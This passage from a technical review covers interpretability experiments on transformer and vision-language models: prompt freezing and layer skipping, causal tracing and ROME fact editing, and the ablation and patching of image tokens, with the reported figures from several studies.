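The pattern also appeared in programming tasks. In StarCoder2, a family of models trained mainly on code, scores levelled off at layer 19 in the 3B model and between layers 20 and 23 in the 7B model. An older Llama model that was poor at programming improved only gradually, with no clear recognition point.

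Sia and colleagues supported their account with an experiment that did not use masking. They trained a small adjustment to one layer of Llama 3.1 at a time, using 800 translated sentence pairs without instructions. Before training, the model continued in the source language. The adjustment worked best in layers below the recognition point. With only 400 pairs, the model could still learn to translate into English when the adjustment was around layers 10 to 15, but it could not learn to translate into French at any layer. These results fit the idea that the lower half of the model determines the task, so adjusting a higher layer is too late to change it.

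### Freezing long prompts in newer models

A chatbot may receive a document of a hundred thousand tokens and write a reply of a hundred. If the upper layers don't need to process the document, skipping that work saves a lot of computation, and several recent methods rely on this. In its review of earlier work, *TokenGate* (2026) describes a group of methods that rank the prompt's tokens at a middle layer and pass only the highest-scoring ones upward. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) freezes a growing stretch of early tokens in deeper layers, on the grounds that their information has already moved forward.

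In *POP*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) in effect repeated the freezing test on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without further training. Every prompt token except the last skipped roughly the last third of the layers. Each skipped layer still computed keys and values from the frozen states, so later tokens could attend to them. The last prompt token and all generated tokens went through every layer, which makes this test milder than the one by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz.

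Average scores across a range of tasks fell from 70.2 to 68.5 for Llama, from 74.0 to 73.2 for Qwen and from 63.1 to 63.0 for Gemma. The next table shows Qwen's results as He and colleagues froze the prompt at lower layers. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several documents, unlike the word problems in GSM8K.

| Share of layers the prompt skips | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 65.5 |
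| 20% | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| 33% | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| 40% | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| 50% | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| 60% | 38.5 | 5.5 |

Freezing half the network barely hurt performance on the word problems, as with Llemma's sums, but it almost halved the score on HotpotQA. Questions about long documents again needed more processing of the prompt. The choice of layers also mattered a great deal. When the prompt skipped the first third of the layers instead of the last third, both scores fell to almost zero.

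He and colleagues then removed the prompt's keys and values from the last third of the layers, so that these layers couldn't attend to it. Scores fell to 2.1 on GSM8K and 1.2 on HotpotQA. They conclude that the upper layers need access to the prompt but don't need to process it further.

He and colleagues also examined why frozen states work in layers that never received them in training. By the top of Qwen, the frozen states differed considerably from the normal ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 (1 means the same direction). For some of the values computed from them, the similarity fell to 0.46, but for the attention output it stayed above 0.96. They believe that averaging over many tokens smooths out the errors. It is also possible that the upper layers give most prompt tokens little weight, so errors in those tokens' states have little effect.

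### Training a model to work without the prompt

*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) provides evidence for that second explanation. Oh, Jeon and colleagues found that attention from generated tokens to the prompt becomes much weaker in the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They hid the prompt from those layers in two ways, by changing an already trained model in place and by fine-tuning the base model on about 178,000 examples with the prompt hidden, so that it could adapt. The fine-tuned models in the table could still see the marker that opens the text at every layer. The HotpotQA figures are percentages of exactly correct answers, and the summary scores measure similarity to a reference summary.

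| Layers that can see the prompt | HotpotQA, in place | HotpotQA, fine-tuned | Summaries, in place | Summaries, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| First 28 | 55.3 | 56.7 | 20.8 | 25.8 |
| First 24 | 37.5 | 55.4 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| First 20 | Not reported | 51.0 | Not reported | 23.1 |
| First 16 | Not reported | 29.1 | Not reported | 22.4 |

Without fine-tuning, hiding the prompt from just the last four layers made summaries worse, much as noise had in the older models. The fine-tuned model summarised almost normally with the prompt hidden from the top quarter of its layers, and lost only about two points with it hidden from the top half. An ordinary model therefore uses the article in its upper layers because it learned to, not because summarising requires it. On HotpotQA, however, even fine-tuning couldn't make up for hiding the prompt from the whole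 upper half.

The same held for very long prompts. On a test that hides one fact in up to about 130,000 tokens of text, the intact model scored 93.3. The fine-tuned model scored 96.8 when the prompt was visible to the first 20 layers, but only 44.2 when it was visible to the first 16. Averaged over 11 general benchmarks, the scores were 51.4 for the intact model, 51.2 with 24 layers and 45.4 with 16. Programming scores fell the least. Attention to the prompt was most selective at layer 3 for programming tasks and around layers 13 to 15 for the others, so for most tasks, hiding the prompt above layer 16 leaves little room to use the relevant parts after attention has located them.

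The opening marker matters more than its content would suggest. Because attention weights add up to one, models often direct much of the weight to the first token when there is no useful information to attend to. Without the marker, the score of the fine-tuned model with 24 layers fell from 51.2 to 49.1 on the general benchmarks, and about 10% of its answers on one factual test ended in repetitive loops, compared with none when the marker was visible. The collapse that He and colleagues saw in Qwen may partly have the same cause, because they removed the first token along with everything else. Noise causes less of this problem because it leaves tokens for the model to attend to.

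Oh and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from that of the text generated so far, which the noise test had combined. In the setting with 24 layers, they also stopped generated tokens from attending to one another in the upper layers, and the average fell from 51.2 to 47.2. Attention in the upper layers is therefore still useful when the prompt is hidden from those layers, because it connects the parts of the answer. This qualifies Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's description of the second phase, in which the current token is processed mostly on its own.

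### Handing a prompt's states to another model

If models gather information in their lower and middle layers, a model that receives another model's internal states should need them in those layers too. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *KVCOMM* with pairs of related models. One model read a document, and the other received a question and some of the first model's internal states.

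Placing the document's hidden states in front of the question helped when they were taken from early layers and inserted at early layers. Inserting them at later layers sharply reduced performance. Replacing the last token's state in the receiving model did even worse. In a pair of Llama 3.2 3B models, it lowered the HotpotQA score to 0.05, from 0.23 with no document. The replacement erases what the receiving model has already computed about the question at the last position.

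Sharing keys and values worked better, because the receiving model keeps its own states and can attend to the document as needed. With keys and values from 70% of the layers, the Llama pair scored 0.65, compared with 0.73 for a single model that read both texts. With 30%, it scored 0.46 when Shi and colleagues chose the layers by a rule that favours middle layers and layers with strong attention to the document, and 0.18 when they chose them at random. When they shared keys and values from one unbroken block of layers in a pair of Llama 3.1 8B models, blocks from the middle worked best.

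The share of layers needed varied between models. With 30% of the layers, a Falcon pair scored 0.59, while a Qwen 2.5 pair scored 0.02, less than the 0.13 it got with no document. The Qwen pair needed 70% of the layers to reach 0.41.

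## Corrupting the subject of a fact and restoring it layer by layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a form of patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a language model stores its facts. Causal tracing corrupts the name of a subject at the input, then restores one clean hidden state at a time to see which ones can bring back the right answer. Scrambling the prompt at a layer instead shows whether the model still needs the prompt there.

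### Three runs of one prompt

The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" should lead to "Seattle". Causal tracing runs it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the prompt as it stands, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so the model usually loses track of which landmark the prompt is about.
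3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state with its saved clean value. The layers above then compute as usual.

If P is the probability of the correct answer in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

For a similar prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.600, that state's indirect effect would be 0.599, or 65% of the total.

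The indirect effects of different states don't add up to the total effect. A clean state at layer 15 gives layer 16 a nearly clean input in the same column, so restoring either state brings back much the same information. Restoring a state also has no effect unless the layers above use the restored information.

### The early site in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

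Restoring a single state had a strong effect at the last position of the prompt in the top layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first effect is expected, because the model computes its prediction from that position. The second peaked at layer 15, where restoring one state recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer for each fact separately, the average recovery was about 11 points, so the peak layer varies between facts.

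They then restored only what the MLPs or the attention parts add to the residual stream. Restoring a single layer's contribution made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention's only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also restored a clean state at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that token position to their corrupted values. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The MLPs in between evidently process the subject in a way the answer requires. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead produced no such difference between layers.

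The subject's last token does not always matter most. The model's prediction of who makes "Windows Media Player" depended on the first word, and its prediction of the city where "Mitsubishi Electric" is headquartered did not depend on "Electric".

### From hidden states to weights

Meng and colleagues propose that middle-layer MLPs take in a state that identifies the subject and add stored properties to it. Attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the last position. On this hypothesis, the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle would be stored in the weights of those MLPs.

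Causal tracing can't by itself establish where the weights store a fact, because the weights are the same in all three runs. It locates hidden states that carry usable information about the subject. A peak in the middle layers would also be likely if the model looked up the city somewhere else. Restoring the embedding of the subject's last token leaves "Space" corrupted, and "Needle" alone doesn't identify the landmark. By the middle layers of the clean run, attention has brought the rest of the name to that token, so restoring that one state restores the whole name. The effect falls again once the last position has received the information needed for the prediction. The test with the MLPs held fixed is evidence against this being the complete explanation, but MLPs may also help to combine the parts of a name.

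Meng and colleagues therefore tested their hypothesis by editing the weights, with a method called ROME. An MLP ends with a matrix W that turns a vector k into an output v = Wk. They treat W as a memory in which the key k stands for the subject and the value v for its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and change W so that the old key produces the new value:

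W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it keeps the changes to the outputs for other keys small. Multiplying W_new by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk), which is v*.

In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for practically every edited fact, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answer should not change, the true answer remained more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Averaged over many facts, edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts.

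### Tracing hardly predicts where to edit

Hase and colleagues compared the two methods fact by fact instead of on average. If the trace for one fact peaks at layer 5 and the trace for another peaks at layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, which has 28 layers. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit layers between 4 and 9, but many traces peaked outside that range, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

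They scored each edit by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

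These figures make the case look slightly stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison using other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Averaged over these combinations, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 points. It did best when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, as in tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer was better than following the trace.

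Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME works at layers where the trace shows little because an edit in one layer can override what several others add to the residual stream. Tracing would then identify which states carry the information in an unedited model, while editing would identify where changing the weights most influences the output. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any given fact, and successful edits at many layers fit that idea. But if an edit works almost anywhere, ROME's success in the middle layers is not the evidence it was supposed to be that the fact was already there.

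In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) demonstrate the problem in general terms. They searched for the best edit to a model's internal states at a chosen location. In their example, the best edits at random locations changed the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

Tracing may still have some practical use. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared edits to layers chosen by tracing with edits to the last three layers of Gemma 3. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in the traced layers and 94.8% in the last three. The traced layers did four points better on one test of generalisation but more than two points worse on a test of side effects. The last three layers are a weak baseline, however, because the hidden states at the subject's position have mostly had their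 effect on the output by then.

### Several layers for one fact

Another explanation of the mismatch is that no single layer retrieves a fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that the subject's column has to pass through in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

Their example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First they froze the subject's states at successively higher layers and found that layer 9 was the lowest from which the model still answered "German". Then they fed the embedding of the name straight into a higher layer and filled the skipped layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. Jumping to layer 5 was too far, because the model answered "English", but jumping to layer 4 still gave "German". From layer 4 they jumped to layer 8. At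 each step they take the longest jump that preserves the answer, and they stop when the subject needs no more processing.

For most facts, the path ended in the early-to-middle layers, which is consistent with the older traces. It usually included more than one layer and skipped some in between. When the researchers extended the search to higher layers, they found a second, longer and deeper path for most facts. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works if it changes a necessary step in producing the answer, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact.

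This is mixed evidence on the strong form of the hierarchy claim. The model processes a name in several ordered steps, but a layer can take its input from four layers below, skipping the layers between. As with deleted layers, the model may still use the skipped layers in a normal run.

### When the subject reaches the last position

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find when information about the subject reaches the last position, testing about 1,200 facts in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They stopped the last position from attending either to the subject or to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by" in "Beats Music is owned by").

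Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in the middle and upper layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the subject does, and this order held when the relation came before the subject in the sentence. The delay gives the subject's column time to collect information, and is consistent with the country swap, which changed the answer until roughly two thirds of the way up the layers.

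To see what information builds up at the subject's position, Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state there into a ranking of tokens and checked the top 50 against words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, close to half matched. Switching off ten early MLPs at that position lowered this share by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%. This supports Meng and colleagues' account of the role of MLPs, though it points to lower layers than they emphasised.

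However, the right answer typically ranked only about 1,000th. It ranked first only in the attention output at the last position, where it did so for 68.2% of the prompts. In about 30% of those cases in GPT-2 XL, an attention head's weights linked the subject directly to the answer. So part of what we would call the stored fact may be in the attention weights that read the subject's column, rather than in the MLPs that fill it.

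The last position may also help to look up the answer. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied the state at the end of questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" The researchers took the difference between the states for Kenya and China, removed the part that encodes the continents, and reversed the rest, which mainly concerns the country. In Qwen 2.5 3B, this changed both the answer and the continent information in later layers, starting while that information was still forming. In a related test with two countries in each prompt, Llama had no sustained range of layers where the request had such an effect, so the timing differs between models.

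### Noise or another landmark

The peak in the traces also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one of the same length, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which almost disappeared with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

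Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model beyond removing the subject, because such inputs never appeared in training. Their evidence comes from another task, where GPT-2 Small must choose between two names in a sentence. Certain attention heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. After replacement, they attended to the swapped name in the same way, but after noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring an earlier set of heads repaired the output completely after replacement but only about halfway after noise.

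Noise may also hide that the subject is a landmark, while swapping in the Colosseum preserves that information. Part of the peak at layer 16 could therefore come from restoring the subject's general category.

The results also depend on how success is measured. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the model's pre-softmax score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The table shows the summed effect at the subject's last token divided by the summed effect at its middle tokens.

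| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject was corrupted with noise and the effect was measured by logit difference, the last token mattered less than the middle ones. Restoring several layers together also exaggerates the peak. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The original study used windows of ten, so this affects its split between MLPs and attention.

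Zhang and Nanda don't regard the results from noise as illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. The choice between noise and replacement sometimes hardly matters. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used the same kind of two-name task and replaced one token's states in a small model with either states from a matched prompt or random vectors. The average logit difference fell from 3.79 to about −0.33 in both cases.

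### What holds up in newer models

Evidence that the subject's last token matters has been more consistent than evidence for any particular layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports the early site at that token in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly in the MLPs. It also reports the site in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides.

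This result is surprising for LLaDA. In an ordinary language model, the last token of a name is the first position that can attend to the whole name, which would explain its importance, but in a diffusion model every token of the name can attend to all the others. Dream started from Qwen's weights and may have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. The peaks in the diffusion models were lower and more spread out, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence. All these traces used noise, so Zhang and Nanda's objections apply to them too.

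*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) broke the early site in LLaDA down further, into attention and MLPs. Restoring attention in the first layer together with the MLPs in the next eight worked as well as restoring the whole early block (0.943 against 0.936), while restoring either part alone did worse. That would make sense if attention first assembles the subject's name and the MLPs then add stored information about the subject.

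The division between MLPs and attention is less settled. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models. Most GPT and Llama models showed the original pattern, but in Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention had a strong effect at the subject's last token. They conclude that these models store many of their facts in attention.

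Choe and colleagues' other tests gave conflicting results about the role of early attention. When they restored the subject's state but held the most important attention layers at their corrupted values, the indirect effect in Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell by only 8%. Holding the MLPs at their corrupted values instead reduced it by 84%. Choe and colleagues attribute the small drop for attention to information taking other routes through attention, and switching off early attention entirely did reduce the number of related words the model produced. Meng and colleagues had already seen strong early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They suggested, among other explanations, that models with fewer layers have to assemble the subject's name within a layer or two. Choe and colleagues found that the number of layers doesn't account for the differences between models, but early attention in Qwen could still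 be assembling the name without storing the fact.

The layer where the trace peaks can change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the trace for the Eiffel Tower peaked at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and at layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". The weights are the same for all three prompts, so at least some of these peaks can't mark the one layer that stores the city. Training a model to follow instructions can also move the peak, as it did from layer 8 to layer 14 in the Qwen3 model traced in *Moir* (2026).

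The layers that matter also depend on the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J. The effect of restoration peaked in layers 2 to 4 when the prompt concerned a rule's formula or its description in words, and in layers 13 to 15 when it concerned a particular instance of the rule. In both cases, the last token of the subject mattered most.

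The subject token loses its importance when the prompt itself supplies the fact. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on prompts that state, for example, that a dog's name is Pepper and then ask for the name. The experiment took a version of the prompt where the dog was called Rocky and patched in states from the Pepper version to change the answer back. Patching at the word "dog" in the question had no effect at any layer. Patching at the position of the name restored "Pepper" completely at every layer until near the top. The test used only seven such prompts, but in these the models took the name from where it appeared in the prompt rather than from the position of the subject in the question.

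## Removing image tokens partway through vision-language models

A vision-language model receives an image as a block of tokens separate from the question. Experimenters can therefore remove or replace the image at any layer without changing the prompt's wording. This is harder with a text-only prompt, where the question and the material it concerns are both text.

### How an image becomes a block of tokens

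*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes how LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many of these experiments use, turns an image into tokens. The model pads the image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. A vision encoder, itself a transformer, divides the square into 24 rows of 24 patches and produces one vector per patch. A small network then converts each vector into the form of a word embedding. The language model receives these 576 image tokens, followed by the question, and runs both through the same layers. InternVL-3.5, a newer model, cuts large images into tiles and adds a reduced copy of the whole image. It merges every four neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 256 tokens per tile.

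Each position attends only to earlier ones, so when the image comes before the question, the states of the image tokens can't depend on the question. The positions after the image have to pick out whatever is relevant to the question.

The image has also passed through a deep encoder, which has 24 layers in LLaVA, before it reaches the language model. The feature hierarchy may already be complete in the encoder, so if the language model does little further processing of the image tokens, that isn't evidence against a feature hierarchy in vision.

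### Discarding the image near the top

Image tokens usually far outnumber the words of the question, so researchers first removed them to save computation. FastV, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the image tokens that the last position attends to most and drops the rest after an early layer. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested FastV on LLaVA-1.5 7B in a setting that saved 87% of the attention computation involving the image. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 62.0% to 57.5%.

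Fan and colleagues then examined which of the model's 32 layers need the image at all.

| Change to the image tokens | GQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.95 |
| Discarded from layer 26 upward | 61.91 |
| Discarded from layer 20 upward | 59.13 |
| Skip layer 20 only | 61.66 |
| Skip layer 26 only | 61.40 |

By layer 26, but not by layer 20, the other tokens evidently hold the information the model needs for these questions. But having the image tokens skip only layer 20 barely hurts performance. Surprisingly, skipping only layer 26 hurt it more than discarding the image tokens from that layer onward. Fan and colleagues suggest that the image adds noise in the top layers, but a half-point difference is weak evidence for that.

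When Fan and colleagues stopped the text from attending to the image in the lowest layers (1 to 7), accuracy fell to 57.18%. Surprisingly, it returned to 61.51% when they left one randomly chosen image token visible and gave it all the attention that normally goes to the other 575. These layers seem to need a token that can absorb the text's attention, as the opening marker of a text prompt does, but hardly need the content of the image.

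The same method, using one token in place of all the image tokens, failed in the middle layers. Accuracy was 49.42%, compared with 51.73% when the image was hidden. Hiding the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention in layers 9 to 15 lowered accuracy to 54.09%, while hiding the 10% that received the least left it at 61.93%.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, disagree about the lower layers. They report strong interactions between image and question in these layers and conclude that most of the visual information enters the question tokens there. Fan and colleagues object that strong attention does not necessarily transfer information, and the single-token test supports this objection, at least for LLaVA on GQA.

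GQA accuracy can also stay high when a model still needs the image. Fan and colleagues removed the image's keys and values from all 32 layers, but only after the model had started its answer. GQA accuracy was still 61.7%, but the score on MM-Vet, which has open-ended answers, fell from 31.2 to 26.1. The model produces the first word of an answer from the last position of the prompt, before the removal takes effect, so the removal can hardly affect a one-word answer.

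### Image tokens from different depths

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) distinguished between needing an image and needing to process it further. They studied LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion weights.

They first used three measures to track how the hidden states change with depth: the entropy of their eigenvalues, an estimate of how many dimensions they occupy, and the angle between one layer's update and the next. All three settled after a few layers for image tokens but kept changing for text tokens.

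Ghosh and colleagues also swapped states between layers to test whether the later layers do anything useful, since settled measurements alone can't rule that out. They combined the text states at one layer with image states from a lower layer and let the model continue from there. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the resulting captions meant almost the same as the originals, however large the gap between the two layers. When the researchers instead used text states from a lower layer, the captions differed more in meaning from the originals as the gap grew.

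An image state from layer 5 can therefore stand in for one from layer 20. This could be because the model no longer uses the image high in the network, in which case any state would work. Removal experiments help settle whether this is the case. Ghosh and colleagues deleted all image tokens above a chosen layer, and repeated this at progressively higher layers. Captions were much worse when the tokens were removed early, and approached their normal quality only when the tokens were kept until late layers. So over much of the network, the model still uses the image but can do so without processing it further, as freezing a text prompt also showed.

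Removing image tokens hurt performance much less on multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. When the model had to give both the letter and the exact wording of the answer, it needed the image until a later layer. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the length of the output, since a model writing a caption, like one writing a summary, refers back to its source repeatedly. The scoring may exaggerate the contrast, as it may have done between GSM8K and the multiple-choice tests.

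Writing out the reasoning didn't make up for the missing image tokens. Ghosh and colleagues had LLaVA and Qwen produce a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning before their conclusion. Removing the image tokens early harmed the caption most and the summary least. When the tokens were removed very early, the models were right more often if they answered immediately than if they reasoned first.

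### What fine-tuning recovers

These models learned with the image present in every layer, so part of the damage could come from suddenly removing it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the image removed above a given layer, training them to reproduce the intact model's output.

Caption quality for ordinary photographs recovered well at most removal depths, and almost completely when the image tokens were removed late. Answers to questions about charts improved much less, and never matched the original model's when the tokens were removed early. A caption needs a rough idea of the scene, which the text tokens can apparently gather in fewer layers if trained to. Reading a value off a chart requires details that the text tokens may not have gathered before the image tokens are removed.

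The target was the intact model's output, so an answer counted as recovered even if both models were wrong. The experiment therefore measures how well a truncated model can imitate the original, and is weaker evidence of how well it can read charts.

### The tokens that cover an object

Researchers can also remove a single object instead of the whole image. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025) replaced the tokens covering an object with an average image token, and LLaVA's accuracy in identifying objects fell by more than 70%. They computed the average from 50,000 photographs and used it instead of zeros because image tokens are typically much longer vectors than text tokens, so zeros would fall far outside the usual range.

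A model can sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, such as a surfboard from a wave. To rule this out, Schaumlöffel and colleagues painted the object out of a copy of each photograph and kept only photographs where the models recognised the object in the original but not in the copy. The table shows percentage accuracy in naming the object and in drawing a box around it. The random tokens made up 8% of the image for LLaVA, about as much as the object, and 32% for InternVL, more than the object covered.

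| Model and task | Intact | Object tokens averaged | Random tokens averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, naming | 58.1 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, box | 35.3 | 5.9 | 35.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, naming | 65.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, box | 47.0 | 7.4 | 45.3 |
| InternVL-3.5 8B, naming | 83.3 | 33.2 | 82.6 |
| InternVL-3.5 8B, box | 72.6 | 11.3 | 66.9 |

Information about an object is therefore mostly in the tokens at its location. Some of it is elsewhere, since LLaVA 7B could still name a fifth of the objects after those tokens were ablated. Widening the ablated area by one token on each side reduced that share to 11%.

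The order of the image tokens matters for drawing boxes around objects but not for naming them. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens, LLaVA 7B named objects slightly better than before (62.4%), but its boxes were almost never right. Shuffling only the tokens within the object left its boxes as accurate as before. They conclude that the tokens together mark out the object's extent and that their arrangement inside it is largely irrelevant. The arrangement does matter for InternVL, whose accuracy on boxes fell from 72.6% to 37.7% in the same test, a drop they don't mention in their discussion.

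They also trained probes to read each token's position in the image from its hidden state. The position was hard to decode by the last layers of the vision encoder, but it became decodable again inside the language model, where decodability peaked at layer 12 in LLaVA 7B and layer 7 in InternVL. So the language model processes the image tokens further, at least to recover their positions. Captions seldom depend on exact positions, which may be one reason Ghosh and colleagues could use earlier image states without changing the captions.

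LLaVA and InternVL use an object's image tokens at different layers. Blocking attention to those tokens, four layers at a time, hurt performance most in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle to late layers of InternVL. Removing image tokens at a given depth may therefore be safe in one model but too early in another.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

Suppose the image shows a circle and the question is "What is the shape of the object in the image?" The model produces its answer at the last position, which can get information about the shape by two routes. On the direct route, the last position attends to the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question tokens attend to the image tokens, and the last position then attends to the question tokens.

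Two earlier studies that used attention knockout disagreed about which route models use. Neo and colleagues found that object information reaches the last position directly, whereas *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that the question's tokens always act as intermediaries. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used patching to find which route a model uses when no attention is blocked.

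Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B. They paired images for which the same question has different answers, such as a circle and a square. They ran the model on the circle but replaced the states of all the question's tokens, in every layer, with those from a run on the square. If the model answered "circle", it had taken the shape from the image tokens, and if it answered "square", it had taken it from the question's tokens.

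They tried this on three tasks, using both simple drawn shapes and photographs. The table gives the share of answers that followed the patched text; the rest followed the image.

| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: what is the object? | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relations: where is one object relative to another? | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Localisation: where in the image is the object? | 0% | 89.9% |

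Recognition of drawn shapes followed the image in 100% of cases, and spatial relations followed the text in 98%. Versions of the model with 8 and 32 billion weights showed the same pattern, though in the smaller one, relations between drawn shapes followed the text in only 79.5% of cases.

To see how this changes with depth, Salazar and colleagues also patched one layer at a time and measured each patch's share of the total effect, as in causal tracing. For recognition, patching the image tokens had a strong effect throughout the network, and patching the question had none at any layer. For relations, patching had an effect at the image tokens in the lower layers, at the question tokens in the middle layers, and at the last position in the top layers. Partway up the network, the information had passed to the question tokens, and patching the image tokens in later layers made no difference.

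### What changes the route

The model located drawn shapes by the direct route and objects in photographs by the text-mediated route, although the question was the same. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because a photograph contains other objects, so the model must first find the one in question. This is plausible, but the two sets also differ in other ways. The pairs of photographs were mirror images, so they tested only left and right, while the shapes could also be at the top or bottom. The drawn version was also less natural for the model than its perfect accuracy implies. The model preferred the answer "center" in 184 of 400 cases, and it scored 100% because the researchers compared only the four permitted answers.

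The format of the answer can also change the route. In recognition, patching the question's tokens changed the output only when the prompt listed the possible answers, and the effect began in the middle layers. Rewording the question made little difference. Across four versions of the relations question, the text determined between 86.5% and 98% of the answers about drawn shapes. So the route depends more on the task than on the wording. Listing the options may turn recognition into a comparison between the object and the words in the prompt, which the model can carry out at the question's tokens.

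### Blocking one route leaves the other

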